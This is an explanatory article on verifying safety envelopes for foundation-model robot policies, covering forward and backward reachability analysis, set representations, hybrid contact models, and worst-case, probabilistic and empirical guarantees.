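# Verifying safety envelopes for foundation-model robot policies with reachability analysis

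## What does it mean to verify a safety envelope for a robot policy?

A robot policy is the rule that turns a robot's sensor readings into its next movement. Engineers used to write such rules by hand. Many of the newest robots instead run vision-language-action (VLA) policies, large neural networks that take in camera images and a written instruction and output motion. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) traces the approach to July 2023, when Google announced RT-2, a language model that could also process images and was trained to generate robot actions directly. Such policies now fold laundry and make espresso. The rule they follow consists of billions of numerical weights adjusted by training, rather than instructions written by a person.

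Reachability analysis, an older method from control engineering and computer science, computes a set that contains every state a system can reach from its permitted starting states under the permitted disturbances. If the set contains no dangerous state, the system cannot reach danger under those conditions. This result covers infinitely many cases, which no test programme could run through. For a robot arm that works beside a person, the goal would be to prove that the arm never comes too close, however the policy interprets its images.

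### What the policy computes

*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the leading designs, from the company Physical Intelligence. The network receives images from up to four cameras (with up to six past frames from each), the robot's joint positions, and text. The text contains the instruction and, optionally, the current subtask ("open the fridge door") and settings such as the desired speed. Four colour images at the network's resolution of 448 by 448 pixels contain 2.4 million numbers, whereas twelve numbers are enough to give the joint angles and speeds of a six-joint arm.

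The output is an action chunk, a short sequence of future commands. In π0.7 a chunk has 50 steps, of which the robot executes 15 or 25 before switching to the next chunk. Most of the company's robots take 50 commands a second, so they start a new chunk every 0.3 or 0.5 seconds. Its UR5e arms, a heavier industrial type, take 20 a second, so they start one every 0.75 or 1.25 seconds. The robot also keeps following the old chunk while the network computes the next one. Ai and colleagues trained for delays of up to 240 milliseconds. With that delay and 25 steps executed at 50 commands a second, the image behind the current command can be about 0.7 seconds old. Someone walking briskly can cover a metre in that time.

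Developers produce the numbers in a chunk in two main ways. One treats motion as language: they divide actions into discrete tokens, the units of text that a language model emits, and the network emits a movement as it would a sentence. The alternative is flow matching, or its close relative diffusion, which starts from random noise. The network takes a chunk filled with random numbers, along with the images and the instruction, and computes a direction in which to shift those numbers. The software takes a small step that way and repeats. In symbols, each step replaces the noisy chunk x by

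x + δ · v(x, images, instruction, τ)

where v is the network's output, δ the step size, and τ the progress from noise (0) to finished action (1). π0.7 takes five such steps. It uses tokens too, but only to train its large vision-language backbone; at runtime the commands come from a smaller flow-matching network, the action expert.

Both methods complicate a proof. With tokens, a tiny change in one pixel can change which token the policy chooses, making the commanded motion jump. With noise, the same image yields a different chunk on every run. The Gaussian noise normally used is also unbounded, so a proof that covers every possible chunk must either limit the noise to a bounded range or fix the noise sample.

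π0.7 has about 5 billion parameters (trained weights), 860 million of them in the action expert. NVIDIA (2026) gives 3 billion for GR00T N1.7, which joins a 2-billion-parameter vision-language network to a 32-layer diffusion network. In November NVIDIA followed it with GR00T 2, which Docca (2026), in *Practice Makes Precise*, presents as a "world action model". Such a model predicts the coming camera images as well as the actions. 易 (2026), in *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？*, puts one action prediction by its fast Turbo version at about 124 milliseconds. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Action* (2026) is another world action model, with 7 billion parameters and downloadable weights. Google DeepMind's newest VLA policy also dates from November, when Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, announced it. The model card for a smaller relative, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), gives no parameter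 count.

Figure, a maker of humanoid robots, splits control among networks that run at different speeds. Figure's *Helix* introduced the split because vision-language networks are general but slow, while motor policies are fast but narrow. *Introducing Helix 02* describes its successor, which has three layers. A slow network interprets the scene and the language, a faster one turns camera, touch and joint readings into joint targets, and a small one, which takes no camera images, turns those targets into actuator commands. On the π0.7 robots, a simple PD controller does this last job by pushing each joint toward its target in proportion to the remaining distance and damping the motion.

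| Model | Action generator | Published size and speed |
|---|---|---|
| π0.7 | flow matching | about 5 billion parameters; 50 commands a second (20 on UR5e arms) |
| GR00T N1.7 | diffusion | 3 billion parameters |
| GR00T 2 | diffusion, with image prediction | about 124 ms per action prediction (Turbo) |
| FLUX 3 Action | joint video and action prediction | 7 billion parameters |
| Helix 02 | layered networks | joint targets at 200 Hz; 10-million-parameter controller at 1,000 Hz |

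General-purpose language models have recently begun to control robots too. In *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, Williams (2026) describes how an OpenAI employee had GPT-6 Astra paint the Golden Gate Bridge with a cheap robot arm. These models are far slower, and 易 reports that Astra took 18.56 seconds per inference on a robot benchmark. The type of model matters less for a safety proof than its interface, since each type takes in images and an instruction and outputs actions.

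Access to the weights matters more, because an analyst needs them to push sets of inputs through a network. Physical Intelligence offers its latest models through hosted inference, mostly in the cloud (*Frontier Models for Every Robot*, 2026), so the customer who runs the robot cannot do that analysis. Some early users also had trouble with their network connections, so a proof must bound network delay too.

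### The closed loop

Write s(t) for the physical state at time step t: the arm's joint angles and speeds, the position of the person, the positions of the objects on the bench. Then

s(t+1) = f(s(t), policy(camera(s(t)), instruction))

The camera turns the state into images, and the policy turns the images and the instruction into an action. The function f, which represents the physics and the low-level controller, turns the state and the action into the next state, and the cycle repeats. A small error in one cycle changes the images in the next, so a proof about individual network outputs is not enough to prove how the robot behaves over time.

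Textbooks give the equations for part of f. The motion of a rigid arm follows from the masses and lengths of its links and the torques at its joints, which engineers can measure within some tolerance. Friction and contact are harder to model. There is no equation of motion for the person, only limits such as a top speed.

The policy has the most exact formula of any of the terms. Given the weights, it is a finite chain of additions, multiplications and simple nonlinear functions, and it is difficult to analyse because the chain is long. The camera has no such formula. What a pixel shows depends on the lighting, the colour of the person's sleeve and the smears on the lens, none of which appear in s, and no one has an equation that produces the real image from the joint angles. The instruction causes no difficulty if the operator fixes it in advance, but a guarantee for every sentence that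 someone might speak is harder to give, because sentences have no natural upper and lower bounds.

The one-line equation also makes these systems look simpler than they are. π0.7 uses past frames sampled a second apart, so the "state" of the loop must include several seconds of stored images. It must also include the part of the old chunk that the robot has yet to execute. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026), a review by the founder of the company STATE16, writes the policy as a probability distribution over actions, given the whole history of observations and the goal. A "policy" can also consist of several networks. In some configurations, π0.7 receives pictures of the desired near future from a separate image generator, which Ai and colleagues built from a 14-billion-parameter model. That generator supplies new pictures at least every four seconds, while another learned policy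 supplies the subtask text. A full proof would have to cover all of these networks.

### Envelopes and reachable sets

The safety envelope of a robot arm that hands parts to a person across a bench is the set of physical states the arm must never leave. It might require that the gripper stay at least 0.3 metres from the person, that no joint exceed a set speed, and that the arm keep to its own half of the bench. An arm that never moves meets all of these requirements, because the envelope doesn't require the arm to do its job. The envelope also doesn't cover harm that can't be detected from physical states. For example, an arm that hands out medicine could stay inside its envelope and still hand over the wrong medicine.

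*Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) surveys the languages engineers use to write such requirements. In signal temporal logic, which handles real-valued quantities over time, the distance clause is □(d ≥ 0.3), where d is the distance in metres and the box means "always". The logic also gives each recorded run a robustness score, which measures by how much the run satisfied or violated the formula. For this clause, the score is the smallest value of d − 0.3 during the run, so a closest approach of 0.42 metres scores 0.12.

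Now suppose the gripper starts between 0.9 and 1.0 metres from the person. It may stand still or advance at up to 0.5 metres per second, and the person may stand still or approach at up to 1.6. After 0.2 seconds the distance can be anything from 0.48 to 1.0 metres. That interval is the reachable set at 0.2 seconds, and all such sets over a time span make up the reachable tube. The lower end reaches 0.3 metres after about 0.29 seconds. A 15-step chunk at 50 commands a second lasts 0.3 seconds, by which time the distance may have shrunk to 0.27 metres, outside the envelope.

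This calculation uses nothing from inside the neural network, so it holds for any policy as long as something enforces the speed limit of 0.5 metres per second. It is conservative because it allows for the gripper moving at full speed toward the person for the whole chunk, which a well-trained policy would rarely do. Computing a tighter set requires knowing what the policy will command in response to the images, which is difficult because the policy has billions of parameters and we have no equation for the camera.

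Nobody can compute the exact reachable set of a real arm with many coupled joints. Tools instead compute an over-approximation, a set that contains the true one and may be larger. If this larger set stays inside the envelope, so does the robot. If it doesn't, the analyst can't tell from this result whether the arm could leave the envelope or the over-approximation is too loose. The looseness tends to grow as the tool uses each set to compute the next one in the loop, and much of the work in set propagation goes into slowing that growth.

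Contact also complicates the analysis because it changes the equations of motion. An arm moves smoothly in free air, but the forces change abruptly when the gripper closes on a part or bumps the bench. A system that moves continuously within each mode and switches between modes is called a hybrid system. If the gripper has touched the part in some states in the set but not in others, the analysis must follow both branches, and a handover involves several such changes in contact.

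A state can also lie inside the envelope and be past saving, because the robot is moving too fast to stop. Or works through a case with a mobile robot in a warehouse aisle. The stopping distance at speed v is

v·τ + v²/(2a) + margin

where τ is the delay between perception and braking and a is the braking deceleration. At 1.2 metres per second, with a delay of 0.25 seconds, braking at 1.6 metres per second squared and a margin of 0.2 metres, the robot needs 0.95 metres. If an obstruction leaves only 0.8 metres of reliably clear space, the software should refuse the motion, however confident the policy is. The states from which some control strategy can still keep the robot inside the envelope form the safe set, which is smaller than the envelope itself.

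Developers already build stops like this. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a separate reasoning model that can detect people nearby and stop the robot safely when someone comes too close. That model is also a large neural network, and the stop is only as dependable as the model's ability to recognize a person. Google DeepMind also recommends adding low-level controllers for collision-free motion and force, and hardware-specific safety mechanisms, around its on-device policy.

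### Worst-case, probabilistic and empirical guarantees

An engineer who promises that the arm will keep its 0.3-metre distance may be making a worst-case, probabilistic or empirical claim, and these differ greatly in strength.

A worst-case guarantee holds for every member of a stated set: every starting distance from 0.9 to 1.0 metres, every approach speed up to 1.6 metres per second, every image in a defined collection. Manganaris and colleagues call this formal verification, a proof that an existing program satisfies its specification. They rank it above falsification, the search for an input that breaks the specification. Falsification is good at finding bugs, but failing to find an input that breaks the specification does not prove that the program satisfies it. In Or's small runtime version of the worst-case idea, the software collects all states compatible with its uncertain sensor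 readings, computes the worst violation of any constraint across those states, and allows the action only if that worst value is within limits. When a shelf partly hides a person, the collection of possible states grows, and the software refuses actions that it would otherwise allow.

A probabilistic guarantee allows a stated fraction of misses among cases drawn from a stated distribution. Conformal calibration is the most common recipe for learned components. Suppose that a vision system estimates the distance to the person and engineers want a margin that covers its error. They gather n cases in which they know the true distance, and give each a score, here the number of centimetres by which the estimate was too large. They pick α, the fraction of misses they will tolerate, sort the scores, and take the k-th smallest as the threshold, with

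k = ceil((n + 1)(1 − α))

where ceil means rounding up. With 200 cases and 99% coverage, 201 × 0.99 = 198.99, so k = 199 and the threshold is the 199th smallest score. The argument rests on ranks alone. If the new case comes from the same source as the other 200, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 201 places in the joint order, and in 199 of those places it does not exceed the threshold. That makes 99.005%. The engineers need no theory of how the errors spread and no look inside the network, which is most of the appeal when the network has 5 billion parameters.

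With fewer than 99 calibration cases, k exceeds n and no finite threshold gives 99% coverage; 99.9% requires at least 999. The 99% is also an average over all the calibration sets the engineers might have drawn. For one particular set of 200, there is about a 9% chance that the true coverage is below 98%. The choice of what counts as a case matters even more. If a case is a single chunk and the arm starts a new one every 0.3 seconds, it runs 12,000 chunks an hour, and 99% coverage allows about 120 misses among them. A whole handover or a whole shift is a more useful unit but takes far longer to collect. The robot's own actions also shape the cases it meets next, so it is hard in closed loop to ensure that the calibration cases and new cases come from the same source.

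An empirical guarantee is a record of trials, such as the collision rates Google DeepMind tracked on specific robots. Docca's figure for GR00T 2 is also a record of trials. It gives an average success rate of 95% over 50 tasks after five demonstrations of each. But it measures success rather than safety, since a robot can fail a task harmlessly or graze someone's hand while completing it.

Even a spotless record supports only a modest claim. If the true failure rate per trial is p and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%:

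1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After 100 clean trials, the bound on the failure rate is 2.95%, so an arm that fails once in every 34 handovers could still complete 100 without a failure. After 1,000 clean trials, the bound falls to 0.3%. To support a claim of less than one failure in a million, the engineers would need about three million handovers without a failure, all under the conditions in which the arm will later work.

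All of these guarantees are conditional, even the worst-case ones. A proof about the arm holds only for the equations in f, so it no longer applies if the gripper carries a heavier part than the model allowed for, or if the person trips and falls towards the bench at more than 1.6 metres per second. A conformal threshold calibrated in a bright laboratory is not guaranteed to hold in a dim workshop. The guarantees also depend on the network's weights. If the weights change, a proof about the old ones does not transfer, and the count of clean trials restarts from zero. Physical Intelligence presents its ability to rapidly update the models behind its service as an advantage to customers. That is probably true for capability, but any proofs or trials that depend on the weights would have to be repeated after each update.

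## How does forward reachability bound a robot and its neural controller?

Forward reachability computes the reachable set one control period at a time. For each period, it bounds the commands the neural network can output, then bounds how the robot can move under those commands.

### One verification, step by step

Suppose a gripper moves along a line toward a person who is standing still, and the envelope again requires a distance of at least 0.3 metres. Ten times a second, a very small neural controller reads the distance d (directly, without a camera) and commands an approach speed of

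u = max(0, d − 0.4)

metres per second. The gripper slows down as it gets closer and never quite reaches 0.4 metres. The function max(0, z) is a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Many networks consist of layers of weighted sums with a ReLU after each sum.

The analyst chooses an initial set, here every distance from 0.9 to 1.0 metres, and works through a cycle:

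1. Bound the controller's output. Since d − 0.4 lies between 0.5 and 0.6, so does the commanded speed.
2. Propagate the set through the plant (the control engineer's word for the physical system) over one control period. The robot holds its command for 0.1 seconds, so the gripper advances by 0.05 to 0.06 metres. The new distance lies between 0.9 − 0.06 = 0.84 and 1.0 − 0.05 = 0.95.
3. Check the result against the envelope. Throughout the period the distance stays between 0.84 and 1.0 metres, which is safe. The check must cover the whole period, since a robot can leave its envelope and return between two readings.
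4. Repeat from the new set.

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a yearly friendly competition among verification tools. In most of its benchmarks, a network samples the state at fixed intervals, and differential equations govern the motion in between. A VLA policy would fit the same cycle with a longer period. For a six-joint arm that executes 15 commands from each chunk, step 1 would have to bound 90 numbers at once. Step 2 would have to cover the 0.3 seconds the arm takes to execute those commands, during which no new image affects its motion.

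After 16 rounds of the cycle, the computed distance ranges from 0.27 to 0.71 metres. The lower end is outside the envelope, so the proof fails at 1.6 seconds. Yet the gripper is perfectly safe. Substituting the controller's formula into the motion gives

d′ = d − 0.1(d − 0.4) = 0.9d + 0.04

where d′ is the distance one period later, and any distance above 0.4 stays above 0.4. At 1.6 seconds the true range is 0.49 to 0.51 metres. The mistake lies in step 2, which combined the smallest distance with the highest speed. The controller commands its highest speed only at the largest distance.

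### The dependency problem

Engineers call this the dependency problem. Its simplest form needs no robot:

x′ = x − 0.5x

Let x start anywhere in [−1, 1]. The right-hand side, x − 0.5x, equals 0.5x, so the true interval halves in width at every step. Interval arithmetic uses only the range of each term, so it treats the two occurrences of x as independent. It subtracts [−0.5, 0.5] from [−1, 1] and gets [−1.5, 1.5], and each further step multiplies the width by 1.5 again. After ten steps, the computed interval is about 58 times as wide as the initial one and 3¹⁰, or roughly 59,000, times as wide as the true one.

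Here a little algebra removes the problem, but nobody can simplify the formula by hand when a neural network stands between the two occurrences of x. The general remedy is to carry the relation along. Write the gripper's distance as d = 0.95 + 0.05ε, where ε is an unknown number between −1 and 1. The speed is then u = 0.55 + 0.05ε, with the same ε, and the next distance is

d′ = 0.95 + 0.05ε − 0.1(0.55 + 0.05ε) = 0.895 + 0.045ε

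which is exactly the true range, 0.85 to 0.94. The method of Trapiello, Combastel and Zolghadri (2023), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes*, rests on this idea. They describe the network and the plant with shared symbols, which preserves the linear dependencies between the two.

Flow-matching policies have the same problem, because the noisy chunk x occurs twice in each step. In *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propagate sets through a small flow-matching policy. They use one list of symbols for both occurrences of x, because treating them as independent would enlarge the result.

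A tool could preserve the relations between periods by treating all K periods as one function of the initial set, which *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) calls one-shot reachability. Putting a new box around the set after every period takes less computation but discards relations each time. The single function becomes harder to bound as K grows, and exact reachable sets for nonlinear systems with neural controllers are intractable, so every practical tool has to discard some of the relations.

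### What each kind of set keeps

The set representation determines which relations between variables the analysis preserves. Althoff, Frehse and Girard (2021), in *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis*, compare a dozen representations by the operations each supports and by how the required computation grows with n, the number of state variables.

An interval box stores a lower and an upper bound for each variable but not how the variables vary together, so it can grow even when the true set does not. This growth is called the wrapping effect. For example, the smallest upright box around a square rotated by 45 degrees is √2 times as wide as the square. If a tool replaces the set with a new box after each rotation, the box is 16 times as wide as the original square after eight rotations, although the true square is back where it started.

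A zonotope consists of a centre c and a list of generator vectors g₁ to g_p. It contains every point of the form

c + α₁g₁ + … + α_p g_p, with each α between −1 and 1

The α's play the same role as ε in the gripper example. Rotating or stretching the centre and each generator rotates or stretches the whole zonotope exactly. The format is also compact, since a box in 12 dimensions has 4,096 corners but needs only 12 generators. However, disturbances and approximated neurons add generators in every period. To keep the list short, tools replace many generators with a few larger ones, which brings back some of the wrapping effect.

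Zonotopes are convex and symmetric, but nonlinear physics can bend a set into a curved, nonconvex shape. A polynomial zonotope can represent such shapes because it also allows products of the α's, such as α₁α₂ or α₁². For example, the points (α, α²) form an arc, which an ordinary zonotope can only enclose in a solid shape. *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* (2022) argues that convex enclosures of neural networks' output sets are often too loose for verification because the sets are so irregular. Products of the α's can also preserve the link back to the initial state. *Utilizing Dependencies to Obtain Subsets of Reachable Sets* (2019) uses that link to find where a smaller initial set would lead and to search for initial states that violate the specification.

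A star set is like a zonotope but allows further conditions on the α's, such as α₁ + α₂ ≤ 1. It can therefore represent a set that has been cut, which is useful when a ReLU or a contact behaves differently on the two sides of a boundary. However, finding the largest value of a variable over the set requires solving an optimisation problem.

A Taylor model combines a polynomial with an interval that contains its error. The torque that gravity exerts on a robot link varies with the sine of the link's angle θ. Between −0.5 and 0.5 radians, θ − θ³/6 differs from sin θ by at most 0.00026, so the Taylor model stores that polynomial together with the interval [−0.00026, 0.00026].

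Taylor models are also a standard way to enclose continuous motion. The solution of a differential equation satisfies

x(t) = x(0) + ∫₀ᵗ f(x(s)) ds

The tool chooses a trial polynomial for x(t) and an error interval around it, then substitutes both into the right-hand side. If the resulting error interval fits inside the trial interval, the polynomial and trial interval together enclose every true solution over that short time step. Otherwise, the tool enlarges the trial interval and repeats the check.

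| Set | What it keeps | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Interval box | bounds on each variable | 2n numbers; grows under rotation |
| Zonotope | linear relations | n(p + 1) numbers; cannot represent most intersections |
| Polynomial zonotope | linear and curved relations | a quadratic map takes about n⁴ operations |
| Star set | linear relations and cuts | an optimisation problem for each bound |
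| Taylor model | a polynomial in the initial state and time, plus an error interval | the number of polynomial terms rises steeply with n |

Full high-order polynomials have too many terms to be practical for large systems. A fourth-order polynomial in 12 variables has 1,820 terms, and one in 72 variables has almost 1.3 million. Even so, *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates* (2025) notes that many set-propagation techniques scale polynomially with the number of state variables, while simulation-based and Hamilton-Jacobi methods scale exponentially.

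Most tools combine representations. According to Sasaki and colleagues, CORA uses polynomial zonotopes for the network, while JuliaReach uses zonotopes for the network and Taylor models for the plant. Researchers are still adding variants, such as the one in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (2026), which appeared in November.

### Enclosing one ReLU

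A zonotope can represent the weighted sums in a network exactly, because they are linear. It can also represent a ReLU exactly if the input is always positive (the output equals the input) or always negative (the output is zero). In the gripper example, d − 0.4 is always positive, so the calculation with ε was exact. When a ReLU's input range includes zero, the zonotope introduces error.

Suppose the input x ranges over [−1, 3]. A zonotope can describe the output only as a multiple of x, plus a constant, plus a new error term, so its upper and lower bounds must be parallel lines. For the upper bound, draw the chord between the two ends of the ReLU's graph, (−1, 0) and (3, 3). It rises by 3 over a distance of 4, so its slope is 0.75 and its equation is 0.75x + 0.75. The lower bound needs the same slope. The difference ReLU(x) − 0.75x is smallest at x = 0, where it equals zero, so the lower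 line is 0.75x. Together,

0.75x ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ 0.75x + 0.75

The zonotope stores the line halfway between the two bounds, 0.75x + 0.375, and adds a generator of length 0.375 to reach both. For any range [l, u] that includes zero, Huang and colleagues give a slope of u/(u − l) and a new generator of length −ul/(2(u − l)).

The lowest point of this enclosure is −0.75, at x = −1, and the highest is 3, at x = 3, so the zonotope's range includes negative numbers, which a ReLU never outputs. Interval arithmetic gives the exact range, [0, 3]. The zonotope is still the better choice in a loop, because the next step usually combines the output with the input again. For x − ReLU(x), whose true range is [−1, 0], the zonotope gives [−1, 0.75] and interval arithmetic gives [−4, 3].

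Star sets can use a tighter enclosure, the triangle between the chord and the ReLU's graph, which has half the area of the zonotope's parallelogram. They can also give an exact result by splitting the input set at zero and tracking each part separately. But each ReLU whose input range includes zero may double the number of pieces, so 20 such ReLUs could produce about a million. Approximation avoids that growth but adds error at every layer. Huang and colleagues consider the accumulated error too large for sets passed through a modern visual encoder, the part of a policy that turns images into features.

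### Contact and hybrid automata

Contact makes the gripper a hybrid system, and the standard model for such systems is the hybrid automaton. *The Theory of Hybrid Automata* (Henzinger, 1996) illustrates the model with a thermostat that has two modes, heater on and heater off, each with its own differential equation for the temperature. The heater may switch on once the temperature falls below 19 degrees, and it must switch on by 18. The condition that permits a switch is called a guard (here, below 19), and the condition for remaining in a mode is called an invariant (at least 18 while the heater is off). A reset describes any sudden change in the variables at a switch. The thermostat needs no reset because turning on the heater doesn't make the temperature jump.

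A simple gripper needs at least three modes:

| Mode | Motion | Invariant | Guard | Reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | fingers follow their speed command | gap to the part is not negative | gap is zero: go to touching | finger speed becomes zero |
| Touching | fingers stay in place while the grip force rises | gap is zero, force at most 5 newtons | force is 5 newtons: go to grasped | part takes on the hand's speed |
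| Grasped | arm moves with the part's extra mass | force at least 2 newtons | force falls to 2 newtons: go to touching | none |

*Grasp Execution Without a Planner* (2026) describes a grasp controller with a similar structure. Its four modes are reach, close, hold and lift, and its state includes one bit per finger that records contact. The controller can return from hold to close, but it can enter lift only from hold. Without mode switching, a controller that treats the object as an obstacle would keep the fingers from ever touching it.

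Suppose the gap between a finger and the part starts anywhere from 10 to 14 millimetres, and the finger closes at 100 millimetres a second. After 0.12 seconds, a finger that started within 12 millimetres of the part has touched it and stopped. A finger that started farther away is still moving at full speed and has up to 2 millimetres to go. The reachable set now lies on both sides of the guard, so the tool must split it and continue each piece with the equations of its own mode. A single convex set around both pieces would include a finger moving at 50 millimetres a second, one millimetre from the part. No finger in this model can be in that state, and the error would grow in later steps.

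The time of contact is also uncertain and could be anywhere from 0.10 to 0.14 seconds. A tool that works in steps of 10 milliseconds finds about four sets that meet the guard, and each starts a new sequence in the touching mode. If every later switch also turned one set into four, five switches would produce 1,024 sets. Althoff and colleagues describe this explosion and its usual remedy, clustering, which merges the sets after each switch into one larger set. Clustering limits the number of sets but introduces a wrapping effect that can quickly make the result useless. Zonotopes have a further disadvantage, because the part of a zonotope that meets a guard is generally not a zonotope, and the tool must enclose it in one.

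A hand with several fingertips has many more modes. If k contacts can each be open or closed, there are up to 2ᵏ combinations, or 1,024 for ten contacts. Sliding increases the number. *Contact Mode Guided Sampling-Based Planning for Quasistatic Dexterous Manipulation in 2D* (2020) distinguishes four possibilities for each contact in the plane: fixed, sliding left, sliding right and separating. Ten contacts then have 4¹⁰ combinations, about a million.

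Most of these 2ᵏ modes are impossible for a single rigid object, because the motion at one contact restricts the motion at the others. In the plane, only on the order of k² modes are feasible. In three dimensions, *Contact Mode Guided Motion Planning for Quasidynamic Dexterous Manipulation in 3D* (2021) reports that one object usually has 50 to 400 modes, few enough to list. So 2ᵏ is a realistic count when contacts can change independently, as with k loose parts in a tray, but it is too high for several fingers on the same part.

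Sequences of modes are harder to handle than single modes. With 50 modes available at every change, four changes allow more than six million sequences. *Simultaneous Trajectory Optimization and Contact Selection for Multi-Modal Manipulation Planning* (2023), which covers planning rather than verification, calls enumerating the contact modes for such sequences intractable in all but the simplest problems. Unlike a planner, a verifier only needs to follow the modes that its reachable set enters. A tighter set triggers fewer guards, so accuracy in free motion also reduces branching at contact.

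Two lines of work avoid listing the modes. Aydinoglu, Fazlyab and colleagues (2020), in *Stability Analysis of Complementarity Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, start from the observation that contact and ReLUs have the same mathematical form. A contact satisfies

gap ≥ 0, force ≥ 0, gap × force = 0

because there is no force until the gap closes. The output y of a ReLU with input z satisfies

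y ≥ 0, y − z ≥ 0, y × (y − z) = 0

They can therefore write the robot and its controller as one system of such conditions and analyse it with a single optimisation problem. They prove that the system is stable, meaning that it settles, but a stable robot could still leave its envelope before it does.

The other approach replaces the abrupt contact forces with smooth ones. *Certified Gradient-Based Contact-Rich Manipulation via Smoothing-Error Reachable Tubes* (2026) bounds the difference between the smooth and abrupt models, treats it as a disturbance, and computes reachable tubes that include it. The guarantee therefore holds for the abrupt model without a separate branch for each mode, and this seems the more promising approach for envelopes. The experiments include turning a cube within a robot hand. However, the method plans motions, and a VLA policy in the loop would add its own uncertainty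 to the tube. The general problem remains open, and *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Hybrid Systems* (2026) still describes computing reachable sets efficiently for nonlinear hybrid systems as difficult.

### Splitting the initial set, and the verdict "unknown"

When a computed reachable set is too loose, the analyst can split the initial set into smaller pieces and verify each one. The whole initial set is safe if every piece is safe. Smaller pieces give tighter results because the dependency error and the ReLU relaxation error both shrink with the range of the inputs.

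In the gripper example, interval arithmetic on the whole range from 0.9 to 1.0 metres failed at 1.6 seconds. Splitting the range in half delays the failure to 2.0 seconds, and splitting it into eight pieces delays it to 3.2 seconds, so eight times the work doubles the horizon. The calculation with ε never fails and needs no splitting, so a better set representation can help more than a faster computer. Splitting also requires much more computation in higher dimensions, because cutting each of 12 state variables in half makes 4,096 boxes. Tools therefore tend to split only where it helps, and they can run the pieces in parallel.

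A verification tool returns "verified" when the over-approximation satisfies the specification, and "falsified" when the tool finds a run that violates the specification. CORA searches for such a run by simulating from random starting states, then confirms it with reachability analysis because ordinary simulations contain rounding and integration errors.

When the tool has done neither, it returns "unknown". Interval arithmetic gives this result for the gripper even though the gripper can never come closer than 0.4 metres. On a spacecraft-docking benchmark, Sasaki and colleagues report that CORA's simulations looked stable while its reachable set exploded. The analyst can split further, use a richer set representation, shorten the time horizon or retrain the controller, but the robot may actually be unsafe in a state nobody has simulated. Better tools will not eliminate "unknown" results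 because, as Althoff and colleagues explain, no algorithm can decide reachability for hybrid automata in general, even when every variable changes at a constant rate within each mode.

### Joining network bounds to continuous motion

A verifier can lose relations between variables where the network's output enters the plant. Some earlier tools converted the set to a plain box there before bounding the network, which discarded the relations the Taylor model had preserved. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning* (Shen and Chou, 2026) uses one format for both the network and the plant.

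Shen and Chou bound the network with CROWN, a method that computes linear upper and lower bounds on a network's outputs. CROWN works backwards from the output, so its bounds account for the layers that follow each neuron and are often much tighter than bounds computed layer by layer from the input. They require the upper and lower bounds to have the same slope, as in the ReLU example, so the result is a linear expression plus an error interval. A linear Taylor model has the same form, so the plant calculation can use the result without converting it to a box.

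At each control instant, the program bounds the controller's command over all states in the current set. It adds the command as a state variable held constant during the control period, then uses the Taylor-model method to propagate the enlarged state in small time steps. The set at the end of the period becomes the starting set for the next. To run this on a graphics processor, Shen and Chou limit the polynomials to linear terms and a few quadratic ones, so memory grows with n² rather than with the number of possible polynomial terms.

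Every operation in the program is also differentiable, so the computer can calculate how a slight change in a network weight or a planned action would affect the size of the final set. Developers can then train a controller to perform its task while keeping its reachable sets small. In Shen and Chou's experiments on a drone and on pushing a T-shaped object, this training made the sets substantially tighter and reduced ordinary performance only slightly. Their planner uses the same calculation to reject actions whose reachable sets enter a forbidden region. It ran at about 10 plans a second on a real Kuka arm pushing the T-shaped object, though they evaluated that demonstration only qualitatively.

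For a simulated swarm of six coupled drones with 72 state variables, the method calculated bounds over 100 time steps of 0.02 seconds in 0.2 seconds. The position bounds were on average 1.37 times as wide as the spread of 100,000 sampled runs. Sampling can miss extreme cases, so the true ratio is probably smaller. The bounds were looser for a simulated arm with ten joints. Over one second of motion, the bounds on the horizontal position of its hand were 1.75 times as wide as the sampled spread. Splitting the initial set into 512 pieces reduced the ratio to 1.53 and took about 0.39 seconds.

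A comparison with interval propagation shows why the extra relations are useful. On the drone equations, an interval-based tool returned sets of infinite size in up to 95% of cases, and its sets remained loose even after Shen and Chou split each initial set into 64 pieces. On a discrete-time network, Shen and Chou's step-by-step method was about 100 times faster than bounding all the time steps jointly, but its sets were slightly looser.

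The bounds become looser as the horizon grows. For a drone under neural control, the typical computed volume was 1.9 times the sampled volume at the original horizon and 18.6 times at a horizon five times as long. These figures exclude the 42% of runs in which the set became infinite. Splitting the initial ranges of the drone's three orientation angles into a total of eight pieces lowered the ratio at the longest horizon to 6.2 and the share of infinite sets to 24%.

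Shen and Chou also list contact-rich dynamics among the unsolved problems, although their planner handles pushing, which involves contact. It predicts the push with a neural network trained on recorded motions, so one learned function replaces the switches of a hybrid automaton. The guarantee therefore covers the learned model of the object, and extending it to the real object requires a bound on the model's error. Shen and Chou suggest conformal calibration to obtain this bound, which would make the guarantee probabilistic.

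## How is the set of states from which a robot can stay safe computed?

The safe set is computed by backward reachability, which starts from a failure, such as a collision, and finds the states from which some controller could still prevent it. Forward reachability instead computes where a given controller can take the robot. The backward calculation uses only the equations of motion, the limits of the motors and brakes, and the envelope, so the result stays valid when the developer updates the policy's weights. The safe set shows only that a safe action exists. To make the robot take it, engineers usually add a runtime filter that overrides the policy near the edge of the set.

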